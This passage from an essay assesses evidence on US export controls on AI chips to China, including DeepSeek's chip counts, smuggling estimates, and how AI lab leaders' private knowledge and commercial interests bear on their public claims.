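Amodei's figure of 50,000 chips may be wrong. In July 2026, Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported, from unconfirmed minutes of an investor meeting, that most of DeepSeek's roughly 20,000 chips had arrived in the previous two months. If the minutes are genuine, DeepSeek probably had far fewer chips before then than Amodei assumed, which would make V3 more impressive.

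In his main conclusion, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China got them too, both countries would have such systems; otherwise, the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting those chips. This is claim (b) with an approximate number of chips, which makes it much easier to test than anything he wrote in 2024.

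He also made a likelihood argument that if the controls had failed, DeepSeek would have had a full fleet of H100s, but most of its reported chips were ones Nvidia could legally sell at the time. Prices support this argument, because an H20 cost far more than an H100 for the same computing speed. A lab with unrestricted access to H100s therefore had little reason to buy 30,000 H20s, unless it wanted them for inference.

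Later evidence supports his argument about smuggling less well. He wrote that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI later estimated that 466,000 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which would cost about $14 billion at $30,000 each. The low end of its range, 211,000 chips, would cost about $6 billion, so he may still have been right.

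Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) came out on the same day and drew the opposite conclusion. It argued the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Some of V3's design supports this, because DeepSeek plainly built it around the H800's slow links. But the argument holds only if China is further ahead with the controls than it would have been without them. Every leading lab was already trying to be more efficient, as CSIS points out, and DeepSeek's founder thought the bans were hurting him.

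### What leaders may have known privately

Amodei told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that Anthropic had for over a year seen DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese lab, so V3 surprised him less than it surprised the public. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, had praised DeepSeek's researchers by July 2024, according to an interview with Liang from that month that ChinaTalk translated. Amodei also said that Anthropic had noticed "quite early" that there were ways to train a model despite slower links between chips. A leader who knew that would have counted the H800s as nearly equivalent to H100s long before DeepSeek published its methods.

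He seems to have known no more about chip numbers than anyone else. He told ChinaTalk that he was relying on Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and that none of the figures were confirmed. The head of a leading lab had at first misread a public estimate, which suggests he had no better private one. Other leaders may have had government briefings or better contacts, but public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

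People in the industry probably already knew about the smuggling. CSIS's industry sources said that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, months before newspapers reported it. Amodei treated smuggling as expected and said the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. A leader who already expected smuggling should have given the summer's exposés a likelihood ratio close to 1, not 1.5.

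Private knowledge of American plans was more important. Each leader knew roughly how many chips their own company would have in 2025 and 2026, and could guess that rivals had similar plans. This suggested that the gap in chips between American and Chinese companies would widen. So the private knowledge we can reasonably infer gave leaders a higher opinion of Chinese engineers but a lower estimate of China's relative supply of chips.

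### Whether the leaders' interests matter

OpenAI wanted faster permits and public support for data centres, and China's rapid construction helped its case. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, which would also hold back a competitor. Both companies would probably have made similar statements whether or not the threat was growing, so the statements alone should hardly change anyone's view of it. Supporting figures can change that view, but OpenAI gave none for Chinese chips.

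Amodei's essay does better on this test. He gave figures that readers could check, corrected his own mistake, and wrote that many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". That remark weakened the sense of alarm that helps the case for controls, but it also suited his company, which competes with DeepSeek.

But his policy did not depend much on the count. He told ChinaTalk that he had long believed the United States must stay ahead. One of his reasons was safety, because a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it making its systems safe. He could have taken a count of 10,000 chips at DeepSeek as evidence that the controls were working, and a count of 200,000 as evidence that they needed tightening. He also wanted the government to ban the H20, and it would have been hard to find a 2024 count of Chinese chips that weakened the case for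 doing so.
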